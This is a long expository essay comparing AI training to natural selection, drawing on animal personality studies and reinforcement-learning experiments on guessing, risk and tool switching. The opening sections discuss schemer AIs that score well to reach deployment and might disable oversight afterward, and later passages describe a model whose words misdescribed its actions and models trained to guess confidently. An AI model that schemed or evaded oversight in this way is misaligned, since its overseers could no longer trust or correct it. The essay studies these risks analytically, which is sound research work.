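The competition described so far is between actions. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris apply the same reasoning to *cognitive patterns*, their term for any computations inside an AI that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for trash whenever it sees some. A pattern gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will spread, Mallen and Shlegeris ask what each one would make the AI do during training, and how much those actions would increase the pattern's influence.

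Their main example is a coding agent whose reward depends on passing tests and on a score from another model. Several quite different motivations would lead it to earn as much as possible:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants the reward itself, or something close to it, such as being the version that training keeps.
- A *schemer* wants something further off, such as power in the long run, and scores well because that is the way to reach deployment.
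- A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrower drives, such as making tests pass and pleasing the user, that together happen to score well.

All three behave alike in training and so earn the same reward, but they may behave very differently afterward. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen writes that an AI seeking long-run power might disable oversight once deployed, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. The great tit experiment has the same limitation in a milder form. The researchers chose parents by score, so they favored whatever made a bird visit four trees quickly, whether that was curiosity, restlessness or a lack of fear.

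When two motivations earn the same reward, something else has to settle which one prevails. The replicator equation shows what that is. Under it, the odds of one pattern against another after training for a time t are

odds at time t = starting odds × exp( [r(a) − r(b)] × t )

With equal rewards the exponential is 1, so the odds don't change. If a language model's earlier training on human text left one motivation ten times as influential as another, it remains ten times as influential. Under the ordinary gradient, however, the gap widens. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the more common of two equally good patterns keeps increasing its lead.

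Mallen and Shlegeris call these starting tendencies implicit priors, and pretraining is only one source of them. Training may favor a motivation that takes less of the network to represent, or one that requires less reasoning on each task. Schemers might be likely because so many long-term goals lead to scheming. These considerations favor different motivations, and the model includes no weights for them. The model is more useful for ruling out motivations that would score badly than for choosing among those that would score well.

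Reward is also not the only thing that selects for dispositions, since developers test AI systems and decide which to release. More seriously, Mallen concedes in a follow-up that the model omits other ways an AI's motivations might change. The AI might reflect on them, or they might change through something like culture as many copies exchange information. He thinks reflection might be the dominant cause. The model is therefore most useful for systems whose behavior comes mainly from training and that have little chance to revise their own aims.

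### Is training selection at all?

A critic can accept all the algebra and still reject the comparison with evolution, because natural selection works on a population in which some individuals die or fail to breed, whereas training can change a single network without anything dying.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope has made this objection in detail. Evolution adjusts a genome, which builds a brain, and the brain learns things over a lifetime that it cannot pass on through its genes. Gradient descent, the procedure that updates a neural network, adjusts the connections of the learner itself and keeps each change. Pope argues that this makes training much more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, and that we can therefore infer little about what training will do to an AI's goals from what evolution did to human goals. Gradient descent also calculates each change from the rewards,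 whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that reward "chisels" habits into a network by strengthening whatever computations came before it, and that a trained agent does not necessarily want reward. An agent rewarded for picking up trash may simply have acquired a habit of doing so. This is a reason not to assume that training produces fitness-seekers, but it is compatible with the behavioral selection model, in which such an agent would be a kludge.

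Experience can change an animal's disposition without selection. *Early-life intraguild predation risk produces adaptive personalities in predatory mites* (Schausberger, Nguyen and Altintas, 2024) studied a mite that preys on plant-eating spider mites. Other species of predatory mite may eat it when it is young, but adult females are safe from those species and hunt their young. The researchers raised mites from the same breeding stock on bean leaves, in groups of 15 eggs. They put two adult females of a dangerous species on half of the leaves and removed them after two days.

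Once the females were adults, the researchers tested each one three times for either boldness or aggressiveness. In the boldness test, a mite could spend two hours in a clean chamber or in one with traces of a predator. In the aggressiveness test, the researchers shut a mite in with an unrelated larva of its own species and recorded whether and when it killed and ate the larva. Females that had lived alongside predators when young were on average bolder and more aggressive than the rest.

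Selection could explain this result, because the predators ate some of the young. About 10 mites per leaf reached adulthood where predators had been present, compared with nearly 13 elsewhere. If the predators had mainly eaten the shy ones, the survivors would have been bolder on average even if no individual had changed. Schausberger and colleagues think this is unlikely. If the killing had been selective, the leaves with the fewest survivors should have produced the boldest adults, but they did not. They also note that consistently very bold and very aggressive individuals became more frequent. Finally, they argue that selective killing would have lowered repeatability, but their estimates are too imprecise to settle this.

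The effects were modest as well. Both differences in average behavior only just reached statistical significance. The repeatability of 0.36 for boldness is for the average of three tests, equivalent to about 0.16 for a single test. The figure for aggressiveness was 0.14. Bolder females laid more eggs, but boldness accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in egg numbers. The study gives reasonable evidence that brief early danger can shift adult dispositions, and weaker evidence that it produces distinct, stable personalities.

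### Selection inside one network

Nearly all of the change that Schausberger and colleagues describe belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation, because the same individuals came to behave differently. Whether training belongs there too depends on what counts as the population. If a laboratory trains eight copies of a model and keeps all eight, no model has been selected over another, and any change in their average boldness falls under transmission. If the population is instead the set of actions within one policy, the same change falls under selection, because the actions stay the same and only their frequencies change.

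The second way of counting is more than a bookkeeping choice only if networks contain something stable for training to select, and Barzdukas and colleagues showed that they can. They first taught a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer science questions as two characters. As "Alice", it answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. The model initially adopted each character about half the time.

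The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labeled A rose from 40 to 63 percent, while its accuracy on those labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero, even though the two sets contained the same questions. The final accuracy on questions labeled A was close to the 65 percent the original model scored before it learned either character. Training had apparently changed which character the model used and left its knowledge mostly unchanged.

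In a larger version, the model learned 20 characters, each of which answered questions under three of six labels. When the researchers rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A, D or F, the one character that answered all three kinds took over. In each of these experiments, one pattern displaced the others because of its consequences, which is selection in the broad sense even though nothing died.

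These experiments do not refute Pope. The researchers planted the characters themselves, gave each a name that made it easy to track, and describe their setup as deliberately simple and artificial. Ordinary training may reshape patterns, merge them or build new ones, and the comparison with learning would then fit better. The experiments show that training can select among existing patterns, but not how much of ordinary training consists of such selection.

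### What holds under either comparison

Behavior that reliably earns more reward than the agent's current average becomes more common, whether an update strengthens a habit or selects a pattern. A developer can therefore look for unintended pressure by comparing the average rewards of cautious and bold attempts at the same tasks. If the bold attempts average 0.6 and the cautious ones 0.5, training will tend to favor boldness unless something else opposes it.

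An agent's starting point matters whether training is compared to selective breeding or to learning. A breeder can select only from differences already in the flock, and a learner builds on habits it already has. Two models trained on identical tasks may therefore end up with different dispositions if their pretraining differed. High reward also doesn't show an agent's motive, because selection and reinforcement both respond to what the agent did.

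Numerical predictions carry over less well. The breeder's equation needs a heritability, but a network trained by successive updates to the same weights has no parents and offspring to compare. Predictions that several behavioral types will coexist are also doubtful for a single policy, because in animals they depend on a population of separate individuals.

The lasting effect of early experience depends on the details of how an agent learns. The mite findings are one reason to look for this effect in AI, and the mathematics of the agent that kept guessing is another, but neither shows how long it would last in a large model. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks in opposite orders, one with the dangerous tasks first and the other with them last, and then comparing how cautious the two copies are.

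## Danger and penalties: when boldness pays

Brown anoles are small lizards that find most of their food on the ground, where larger lizards can catch them. *Predator-driven natural selection on risk-taking behavior in anole lizards* (Lapiedra, Schoener and colleagues, 2018) tested whether danger selects for some dispositions over others. The researchers moved 274 adult anoles to eight small islands in the Bahamas that had no resident lizard predators.

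Before the move, the researchers tested each anole in an outdoor cage. The anole spent five minutes in a wooden refuge from which it could see a live curly-tailed lizard, a larger species that hunts anoles on the ground. The researchers then removed the predator, waited five minutes and opened the refuge. They measured exploration by how long the anole took to poke its head out. They also timed how long it then stayed in the open before climbing a perch or hiding under rocks.

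The researchers X-rayed and tagged every anole and assigned it to an island at random. A week later they released curly-tailed lizards on four of the islands, also chosen at random. After four months they caught the surviving anoles.

| Islands | Females that survived better | Share of variation in female mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Without predators | Those quick to start exploring | 13.9 percent |
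| Without predators | Those with long hind legs for their size | 19.1 percent |
| With predators | Those that spent little time on open ground | 22.5 percent |
| With predators | Those with small bodies | 9.8 percent |

On the islands with predators, exploration speed made no detectable difference to an anole's survival, but time on the ground did. Danger selected against the particular act that put an anole within reach of a curly-tailed lizard, rather than against boldness in general. If training works the same way, a penalty for deleting files should make an agent slower to delete files but may do little about guessing or overspending.

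The table covers only females, because behavior did not significantly predict survival in males. Lapiedra and colleagues suggest that the predators affected females more. Female mortality was clearly higher on the predator islands, and the surviving females there were in worse condition. The difference in male mortality fell just short of significance (p = 0.086). But a significant result in only one sex is weak evidence that the sexes differ. The paper's abstract presents the findings without mentioning sex.

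Anoles on predator islands were also on the ground less often, in 16.9 percent of observations compared with 41.4 percent on islands without predators, and they perched more than twice as high. Some of this may be selection, since ground-dwelling females died more often, and some is probably individual lizards learning to stay off the ground. The experiment followed one generation of adults, so it shows selection on behavior but not whether the next generation would have inherited the difference.

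### Do risk-takers die younger?

According to one influential theory, bold, active and aggressive animals breed fast and die young, while shy ones breed slowly and live longer. Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä (2020), in *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, tested the claim about survival. Of the 100 papers that reached the last stage of their search, only three had separated lasting differences between animals from day-to-day variation. They therefore asked other researchers for raw data and calculated most of the correlations themselves. This gave them 125 estimates from 24 species, including four estimates from the anole experiment.

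They scored every behavior so that a higher number meant more risk. A positive correlation therefore means that risk-takers lived longer.

| Studies | Estimates | Average correlation with survival | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 125 | 0.072 | −0.105 to 0.201 |
| In the wild | 46 | 0.156 | 0.019 to 0.314 |
| In the laboratory | 79 | −0.043 | −0.284 to 0.261 |

The studies showed no sign of the general reduction in survival that the theory predicts, and risk-takers in the wild tended to live longer. The intervals for the wild and laboratory studies overlap a great deal, so the difference between the two settings is less certain than the positive result in the wild. The wild studies were also mostly of birds and small mammals, while the laboratory studies were almost entirely of invertebrates.

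An average correlation near zero can hide strong links in opposite directions, as it would if boldness shortened life in half of all species and lengthened it equally in the other half. Moiron and colleagues therefore also estimated the typical size of the correlation regardless of its sign. It was 0.209, which means that behavior is associated with 4.4 percent of the variation in survival. That figure is only a rough guide, because sizes can't be negative and so the estimate will always come out above zero. Sampling error accounted for only about a fifth of the variation among the 125 estimates, which is better evidence that the links differ.

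Twelve of the estimates come from data connected with Jonathan Pruitt, whose work on spiders led to the retractions described earlier. Eight are from two papers that Pruitt co-wrote and four from an unpublished dataset. All twelve are laboratory estimates, so the positive result in the wild does not depend on them.

Moiron and colleagues think risk-takers most likely live longer because they get more food, which keeps them in better condition and helps them escape or withstand dangers that would kill a weaker animal. Laboratory animals have plenty of food and no predators, so boldness would neither get them better fed nor put them in danger. Bold animals could also appear to survive longer because they are easier to find again, which the researchers tried to rule out by excluding datasets where this could have biased the result.

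The meta-analysis did not test this explanation, and individual studies have mixed results. *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees* reports that birds that fed more also returned to food sooner after a predator scare, but neither habit predicted whether they survived the year. *Harvest and natural predation shape selection for behavioural predictability* reports that in a hunted population of male wild turkeys, birds that kept closer to open ground and habitat edges were less likely to survive.

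Survival is also only part of fitness. Eccard, Herde and colleagues (2022), in *Fitness, risk taking, and spatial behavior covary with boldness*, tested common voles in the laboratory and released the boldest and the shyest into grassland enclosures. Each population had two bold and two shy animals of each sex. Fences kept out ground predators but not birds, and the researchers mowed a strip along the walls to remove cover. Over five weeks the bold voles took more risks and survived about as well as the shy ones. Bold females did not have more offspring than shy females, but bold males fathered more than shy males, an advantage that survival data alone would not have shown.

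In the vole study, the shy voles were about 10 percent heavier, which is some evidence against the idea that bold animals are simply the ones in good condition. But weight is a crude measure of condition, and an age difference might explain the gap.

### What an animal has to lose

A risk that makes sense for an old bird in its last breeding season may be foolish for a young one with years ahead of it. Biologists call this asset protection, where the "asset" is the number of offspring an animal can still expect to have. In *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, Dingemanse and Wolf (2010) use "risk" to mean actions that put the animal's life in danger, not merely actions whose payoff varies.

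Suppose an animal that plays safe can expect V more offspring over the rest of its life. A risky action brings g extra offspring now but kills the animal with probability d. Playing safe is worth V, and taking the risk is worth g + (1 − d)V. The risk pays when

g > d × V

A bird that expects to raise four more chicks should take a 5 percent risk of death only if it gains more than 0.2 of a chick, while a bird that expects one more needs to gain only 0.05. If these differences in expected chicks last, they should produce lasting differences in boldness. They should also link boldness with aggressiveness, because picking a fight and feeding near a predator both risk the bird's future chicks.

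*An Age-Structured Approach to Modelling Behavioural Variation Maintained by Life-History Trade-Offs* (Chan and Kim, 2014) summarizes a simulation by Max Wolf and colleagues. Simulated animals that explored their surroundings thoroughly had fewer offspring at first but more later, and they evolved to be cautious toward predators and rivals. Those that explored superficially bred sooner and evolved to be bold and aggressive.

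Marion Nicolaus and colleagues tested the idea on wild great tits in an experiment published in 2012. They changed how many chicks parents had to raise, which altered the parents' own chances of survival, and compared the parents' exploration scores before and after. Birds whose prospects had worsened became faster explorers relative to birds whose prospects had improved, as asset protection predicts. The experiment used exploration of an unfamiliar room as a stand-in for risk-taking, though the room contained no predator.

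In *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season*, Bednarz found that yellow-necked mice did not explore an open arena in the pattern that asset protection predicts. Bednarz points out that this prediction depends on how risk, reward and survival are connected, and small changes to the formula can alter it.

The formula assumes that the gain is a fixed number of offspring. If the risky action instead brings food that raises the animal's future prospects by a fraction k, the risk is worth taking when (1 − d)(1 + k)V > V. V cancels, leaving k > d/(1 − d), so birds with long and short futures should behave alike.

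The formula also assumes that every animal faces the same danger. If a bird in good condition expects four more chicks and has a 1 percent chance of being caught, its threshold is 0.04. A weak bird that expects one chick and has a 5 percent chance of being caught has a threshold of 0.05. The strong bird should then be slightly bolder, even though it has more to lose. This would fit the longer lives of risk-takers in the wild, and it means that bold animals in good condition don't refute the basic algebra.

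Differences in prospects also do not always last. Dingemanse and Wolf describe a model in which animals that take risks and survive build up assets and so become more cautious, which reduces the differences between individuals. In another model, animals in good condition are safer when bold, and boldness improves their condition further, so the differences persist.

### Agents whose episodes reset

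An agent in training can also have something to lose, namely the reward it could still earn in the current episode. But the environment resets when the episode ends, so the loss doesn't carry over to the next one.

Suppose a coding agent has an 80 percent chance of passing its tests. A shortcut has a 5 percent chance of wrecking the project, but otherwise raises the chance of passing to 90 percent. If training scores a wrecked project the same as a failed test, the shortcut is worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is more than 0.8, so training would favor it. Now suppose the project is a user's only copy, and losing it does as much harm as ten passes do good. The risk is still 5 percent, but the shortcut is now worth only 0.855 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.355.

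The formula also predicts that an agent should become reckless when it is already failing. Suppose an action has a 50 percent chance of wrecking everything, but otherwise adds 20 percentage points to the chance of passing. It would lower the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.5 for an agent with an 80 percent chance of passing, but raise it from 0.1 to 0.15 for an agent with a 10 percent chance. A developer could check whether destructive commands become more common late in attempts that are going badly.

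Resets also let a policy learn from fatal failures, which a mouse killed by an owl can't do. In the arena experiment described earlier, where a robot chased mice and fired puffs of air at them, the mice avoided the robot after a single bad encounter. Han and colleagues report that their reinforcement learning agents typically needed several. They argue that standard agents have no counterpart to death, so these agents give too little weight to rare but fatal outcomes and take too many risks.

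This is plausible, but the scoring may also have encouraged haste by discounting later rewards. The agent finished a run in 7.09 steps on average, and the mice took 14.04. About 28 percent of mouse runs included waiting near the start, while the agent never waited in 1,000 runs. Suppose an agent could choose between succeeding 86 percent of the time in 14 steps, as the mice did, and succeeding 80 percent of the time in 7. If success scores +1 and failure scores −1, the slow way is worth 0.72 and the fast way 0.60 before discounting. Discounting multiplies the first figure by γ¹⁴ and the second by γ⁷, so the fast, riskier way is worth more whenever γ is below about 0.974. At γ = 0.95, it is worth 0.42 and the slow way 0.35. A designer who picks γ to make training run smoothly may therefore make caution less rewarding than haste without noticing.

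Han and colleagues got the agent to wait by changing what it learned to value. At each step, they estimated how much the outcome varied with the agent's next action and subtracted a penalty that grew with this variation. The penalty was largest when the robot appeared or came close. They combined it with the 200-fold increase in negative rewards, which had not produced waiting on its own. The new agent waited in about 32 percent of runs and took 13.89 steps on average. The overlap between the places it visited and the places the mice visited rose from 20.9 to 86.1 percent.

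The researchers designed these changes to make the agent more like a mouse, so the resemblance is not independent evidence about how caution arises. The results do show that an agent can behave cautiously without any risk of dying. An existing method that penalizes surprises of every kind did not produce waiting, and Han and colleagues warn that too large a penalty can make the agent overly cautious.

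Han and colleagues also let ChatGPT-4, now an old model, control the simulated mouse, with instructions that gave no hint about strategy. The model dodged the robot when it saw it, but entered the arena without hesitating, while writing that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal". They ran only a small number of trials because of cost, but the mismatch between the model's words and actions is still a reason to judge an agent's caution by its actions, as with the models that misdescribed their own habits.

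### When guessing pays

Test scores can reward boldness in much the same way. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and loses L points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. Answering therefore pays when

p > L / (1 + L)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
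|---|---|
| 0 | 0 percent |
| 1/4 | 20 percent |
| 1 | 50 percent |
| 3 | 75 percent |
| 9 | 90 percent |

For many years the SAT, an American university admissions test, took off a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option question. A student who guessed blindly had a 20 percent chance of being right and gained nothing on average. Without a penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile.

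Many tests of language models have no such penalty. Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Most of the widely used benchmarks they examined gave "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so developers who wanted a high ranking had a reason to build models that guess. They propose that test instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer, to make clear how confident a model should be before it answers.

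In figures that OpenAI published with the paper, which of two models ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. On a set of short factual questions, the older model, o4-mini, was right 24 percent of the time, wrong 75 percent and abstained on 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22 percent of the time, wrong 26 percent and abstained on 52 percent. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining scores 0, o4-mini averages −0.51 per question and GPT-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead.

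Benchmarks influence training through developers' choices, but a training reward with no penalty for wrong answers changes the model directly. Suppose a model guesses with probability q, and its guesses are right with probability c. If a right guess earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, its average reward is qc, while abstaining earns 0. Under the replicator equation, behavior that earns less than the average becomes rarer, so abstaining declines as long as some guesses are right. If 30 percent of guesses are right and a wrong one loses 1 point, a guess earns −0.4 points on average and abstaining becomes more common.

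*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), by Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning cut the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable mathematics problems, in some cases by 80 percent or more. The researchers wrote these problems to have no answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing. No guess can be right on such a problem, so the models probably picked up the habit of guessing from solvable training problems, where declining was never rewarded. When unanswerable problems made up 10 percent of the training set, models regained much of their willingness to decline and lost little accuracy on solvable problems.

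A penalty can have a similar effect. *TruthRL* (2025), by Zhepei Wei and colleagues, used rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong one, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Compared with training that scored responses only as right or wrong, this reduced false answers by 28.9 percent across four benchmarks.

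Mehul Damani and colleagues tried another approach in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They had the model state its confidence along with its answer. The answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and they subtracted the square of the difference between that score and the stated confidence. Suppose the model has a 30 percent chance of being right. If it states 30 percent, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7² − 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.09. If it states 90 percent, the average is 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.1² − 0.7 × 0.9² = −0.27. Stating its confidence honestly always gives the model the highest average reward. Damani and colleagues found that this method made stated confidence more accurate without lowering the share of right answers, while the ordinary reward made it less accurate. An honest model never gains by abstaining under this rule, so it keeps guessing, but it tells the user how unsure it is.

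Penalties on wrong answers work well only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 90 percent, when it is actually 60 percent, will answer and lose 0.6 points on average. Reinforcement learning may make such overconfidence more likely. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) shows that rewarding a model tends to raise the probability it assigns to outputs it already favored. However, these are probabilities of words, and a model can assign high probability to its wording even when its answer is wrong.

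If the penalty for a wrong answer is too high, training will push a model toward abstaining on almost everything. This happens, for example, when a wrong answer loses 9 points and the model seldom has a 90 percent chance of being right. The model may then answer so rarely that it is slow to start answering again, even after the developer lowers the penalty.

For an agent, the closest equivalent to abstaining is stopping to ask the user. If a training environment has no user to reply, asking uses up a step and earns nothing. By the same arithmetic, training would then favor agents that guess missing requirements, though the experiments above tested question answering, not this kind of work.

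### What post-training does to a model's taste for gambles

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further in several ways. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, studied how this post-training affects a model's attitude to risk. They gave small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use, in which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. They asked the questions in a neutral tone, a tone that encouraged risk and a tone that encouraged caution.

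| Model | Neutral | Encouraging risk | Encouraging caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before post-training | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before post-training | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

The instruction-tuned versions, which had learned to follow users' requests, were slightly more cautious by default and responded much more strongly to the tone of the prompt. For Llama, the gap between the risky and cautious prompts rose from about 10 points to 27. In biological terms, the change in plasticity was much larger than the change in average disposition.

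"Risk" here means an uncertain payoff, not the danger to life in asset protection. The test also mixes a taste for risk with skill at arithmetic. One question offers $1,000 in cash, a 50 percent chance of $5,000, a 25 percent chance of $10,000 or a 5 percent chance of $100,000. The last option counts as the riskiest, but it also has the highest average payoff, $5,000, so a model that simply chose the highest average would appear to seek risk.

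Wang and colleagues also had the models choose between pairs of lotteries and looked for a formula that would predict their choices. The best formula predicted 94 percent of the instruction-tuned Llama model's choices and 70 percent for the version without post-training. For Qwen, the figures were 83 and 75 percent. Post-training seems to have made these models' choices more predictable, though the comparison covers only two pairs of models.

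The study is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. The least predictable model, at 60 percent, was a Llama model that DeepSeek had adapted for reasoning, but it had learned by imitating a larger model's output rather than from its own rewards. Wang and colleagues also found that training a model on lotteries shifted its choices more reliably than changing the prompt did, although a model that has learned to avoid gambles may change in other ways too.

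## Failure and novelty: when persistence and exploration pay

A song thrush breaks snails open by beating them on a stone. If the shell doesn't break, the thrush can hit it again, carry it to another stone, or give up and look for other food. Another blow makes sense if the last one was badly aimed, but not if the shell is too thick, and the thrush can't tell which from a single failure.

According to Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, a 1976 result in foraging theory, an animal should leave a feeding spot when its rate of gain there falls to the average for the whole habitat. Suppose another minute of hammering gives the thrush a 20 percent chance of opening the snail. If the thrush usually gets a snail every four minutes, a minute spent elsewhere yields an average of a quarter of a snail, so it should leave. If it usually gets one every ten minutes, it should keep hammering. Persistence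 is therefore more useful where food is scarce.

The rule assumes that the thrush knows what it could get elsewhere. Usually it has to learn this from experience, which can bias its estimate in a predictable direction.

### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that any learner that repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first seem worse than they are. This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, not even a cold one (*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*). A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, but a learner that underrates an option avoids it, so nothing corrects the mistake. The bias is strongest against risky and unfamiliar options.

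Learners can come to underestimate an option even if they only sample it less after poor results, rather than avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten new ones dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new payoff dilutes them much less, and the expected final average is −2/3. Across all possible starts, the learner's estimate averages −0.14, and 59 percent of learners end up below the true value.

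The learner in this example only takes averages, so the bias comes entirely from how much evidence it gathers. Ideal Bayesian learners, who weigh their evidence perfectly, do better. Denrell proves that their beliefs are right on average, but that under standard assumptions most of them are still too pessimistic, balanced by a minority who are too optimistic by a larger amount. The bias disappears with enough further samples.

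How badly a learner suffers depends on how fast it learns and how strictly it follows its current opinion. Toyokawa, Gaissmaier and Liljeholm (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, simulated a choice between a safe option that always pays 1 and a risky one that pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. After each choice, the learner moves its estimate of that option a fraction α of the way toward the new payoff. A second number, β, sets how strongly it favors the option that currently looks better. At β = 3, for example, it picks an option that looks better by half a point 82 percent of the time. In the long run the learner comes to prefer the safe option, which is the worse one, whenever

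α(β + 1) > 2

A fast learner with α = 0.5 falls into this trap once β exceeds 3, and a slow learner with α = 0.2 only once β exceeds 9. Denrell and March likewise found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but that it also makes learners stick longer with options that really are bad.

Toyokawa and colleagues mention bumblebees, honeybees and pigeons as species with learned biases about risk. In their simulations of learning in groups, learners that partly copied others' choices overcame such a bias because they went back to the risky option often enough to discover its value. Experiments with 585 people fitted the model.

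Learners can fail to return to an option that has improved even when they can see what it pays. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which payoffs changed over time and some participants could see what the unchosen option would have paid. In the second part of the task, these participants chose the better option 52 percent of the time when an option had been improving, against 64 percent when one had been getting worse. The gap was wider among participants who saw only the payoffs from the options they chose, at 44 against 67 percent, which suggests that lack of information made the problem worse but was not its only cause.

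One unlucky attempt affects an agent in training less than it affects a cat, because each update averages over many attempts. But as the earlier arithmetic showed, the ordinary gradient is slow to raise the probability of an action that has become rare, so a good action the model seldom tries can remain underused for a similar reason.

### A key that no longer opens the chest

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested what reinforcement learning does to an agent whose familiar method fails. Training might make the agent stubborn, since the familiar method usually earns the reward, or quicker to adapt, since switching at the right moment earns it too. It is hard to tell what an ordinary language model should do, because nobody knows exactly what it learned from its training text. The researchers therefore built a small world in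 which they could calculate the right answer.

The agent stands in a room with one to three obstacles blocking the exit, such as a locked chest. Beside each obstacle are two tools, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80 percent of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a small share of cases, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. In both cases, the agent sees only the message "nothing" when the key fails. It scores 1 if it leaves the room within the step limit and 0 otherwise. The test covers nine such rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, and the environment contains 30 more that are not tested.

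If the lock has changed in a share ν of cases, the chance that it has changed after the key has failed k times is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ)

The 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails through bad luck. With ν at 5 percent, π rises to 21 percent after one failure, 57 percent after two and 87 percent after three. If the agent has one try left, the hammer succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π). Switching to the hammer is better once π passes 44 percent, which happens here after the second failure.

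The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million written-out games played by a scripted *Bayesian player*. The player began with the usual tool and after each failure switched with probability π(k), so after two failures it picked up the hammer 57 percent of the time. The models learned to hedge almost exactly as the player did. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning that compared groups of attempts at the same problem.

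| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Chance that it has changed | Switching before training | Switching after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1 | 21 percent | 22 percent | 10 percent |
| 5 percent | 2 | 57 percent | 56 percent | **77 percent** |
| 30 percent | 1 | 68 percent | 67 percent | 84 percent |

Training made the models more decisive without making them stubborn. They switched to the hammer less often when another try with the key was more likely to win, and more often when the hammer was. They learned to do this because always choosing the better option earns more reward than hedging. After two failures of the more reliable rule, for example, the hammer wins 57 percent of the time and the key 35 percent, so a player that hedges between them, as the Bayesian player does, wins only about 47 percent of the time. On new problems, training closed between 74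 and 95 percent of the gap between the original models' rewards and the best possible.

As a side effect, the trained model's choices no longer indicate how sure it is. If the lock has changed in 57 percent of cases, a model that switches 77 percent of the time is acting well, but anyone who read its choice probabilities as beliefs would think it overconfident.

### When the right switch is rare

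In those first experiments, the models had seen many well-timed switches before reinforcement learning began. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then made such switches rare by replacing most of the Bayesian player's games with games from a player that kept using the key until it had failed four times, when switching was too late to help. Of the decisions made after two failures, the share that were switches ranged from 1 in 23 down to 1 in 23,000.

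Nine out of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch at 1 in 23, but none of 90 runs did at 1 in 232 or rarer. In those 90 runs, training cut the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works.

Of 210 runs, 138 didn't learn to switch tools on any of the nine rules, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 learned it on some. The successful runs seem to have picked up a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one of them, the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

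The number of groups in which at least one attempt switched at the right moment and won predicted whether the model would learn the switch. If every attempt in a group fails, no attempt beats the average and the group contributes nothing to the update. The researchers could use the original model to calculate how many successful groups to expect before training began. About 10 such groups gave a one in ten chance of learning the switch, about 35 gave even odds, and about 80 gave a nine in ten chance.

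The number of groups matters more than the number of attempts because a second winner in the same group adds little. Suppose a run has 102,400 attempts, the lock has changed in 5 percent of problems, and an attempt at one of those has a 2 percent chance of switching in time and winning. Divided into groups of 4, the attempts cover 25,600 problems, of which 1,280 have a changed lock. Each of those groups has a 7.8 percent chance of containing a winner, so about 99 should contain one. Divided into groups of 256, the attempts cover only 400 problems, of which 20 have a changed lock, and nearly all of those 20 groups should contain a winner. In the experiment, the agent learned to switch in nine of ten runs with groups of 4 and in one of ten with groups of 256.

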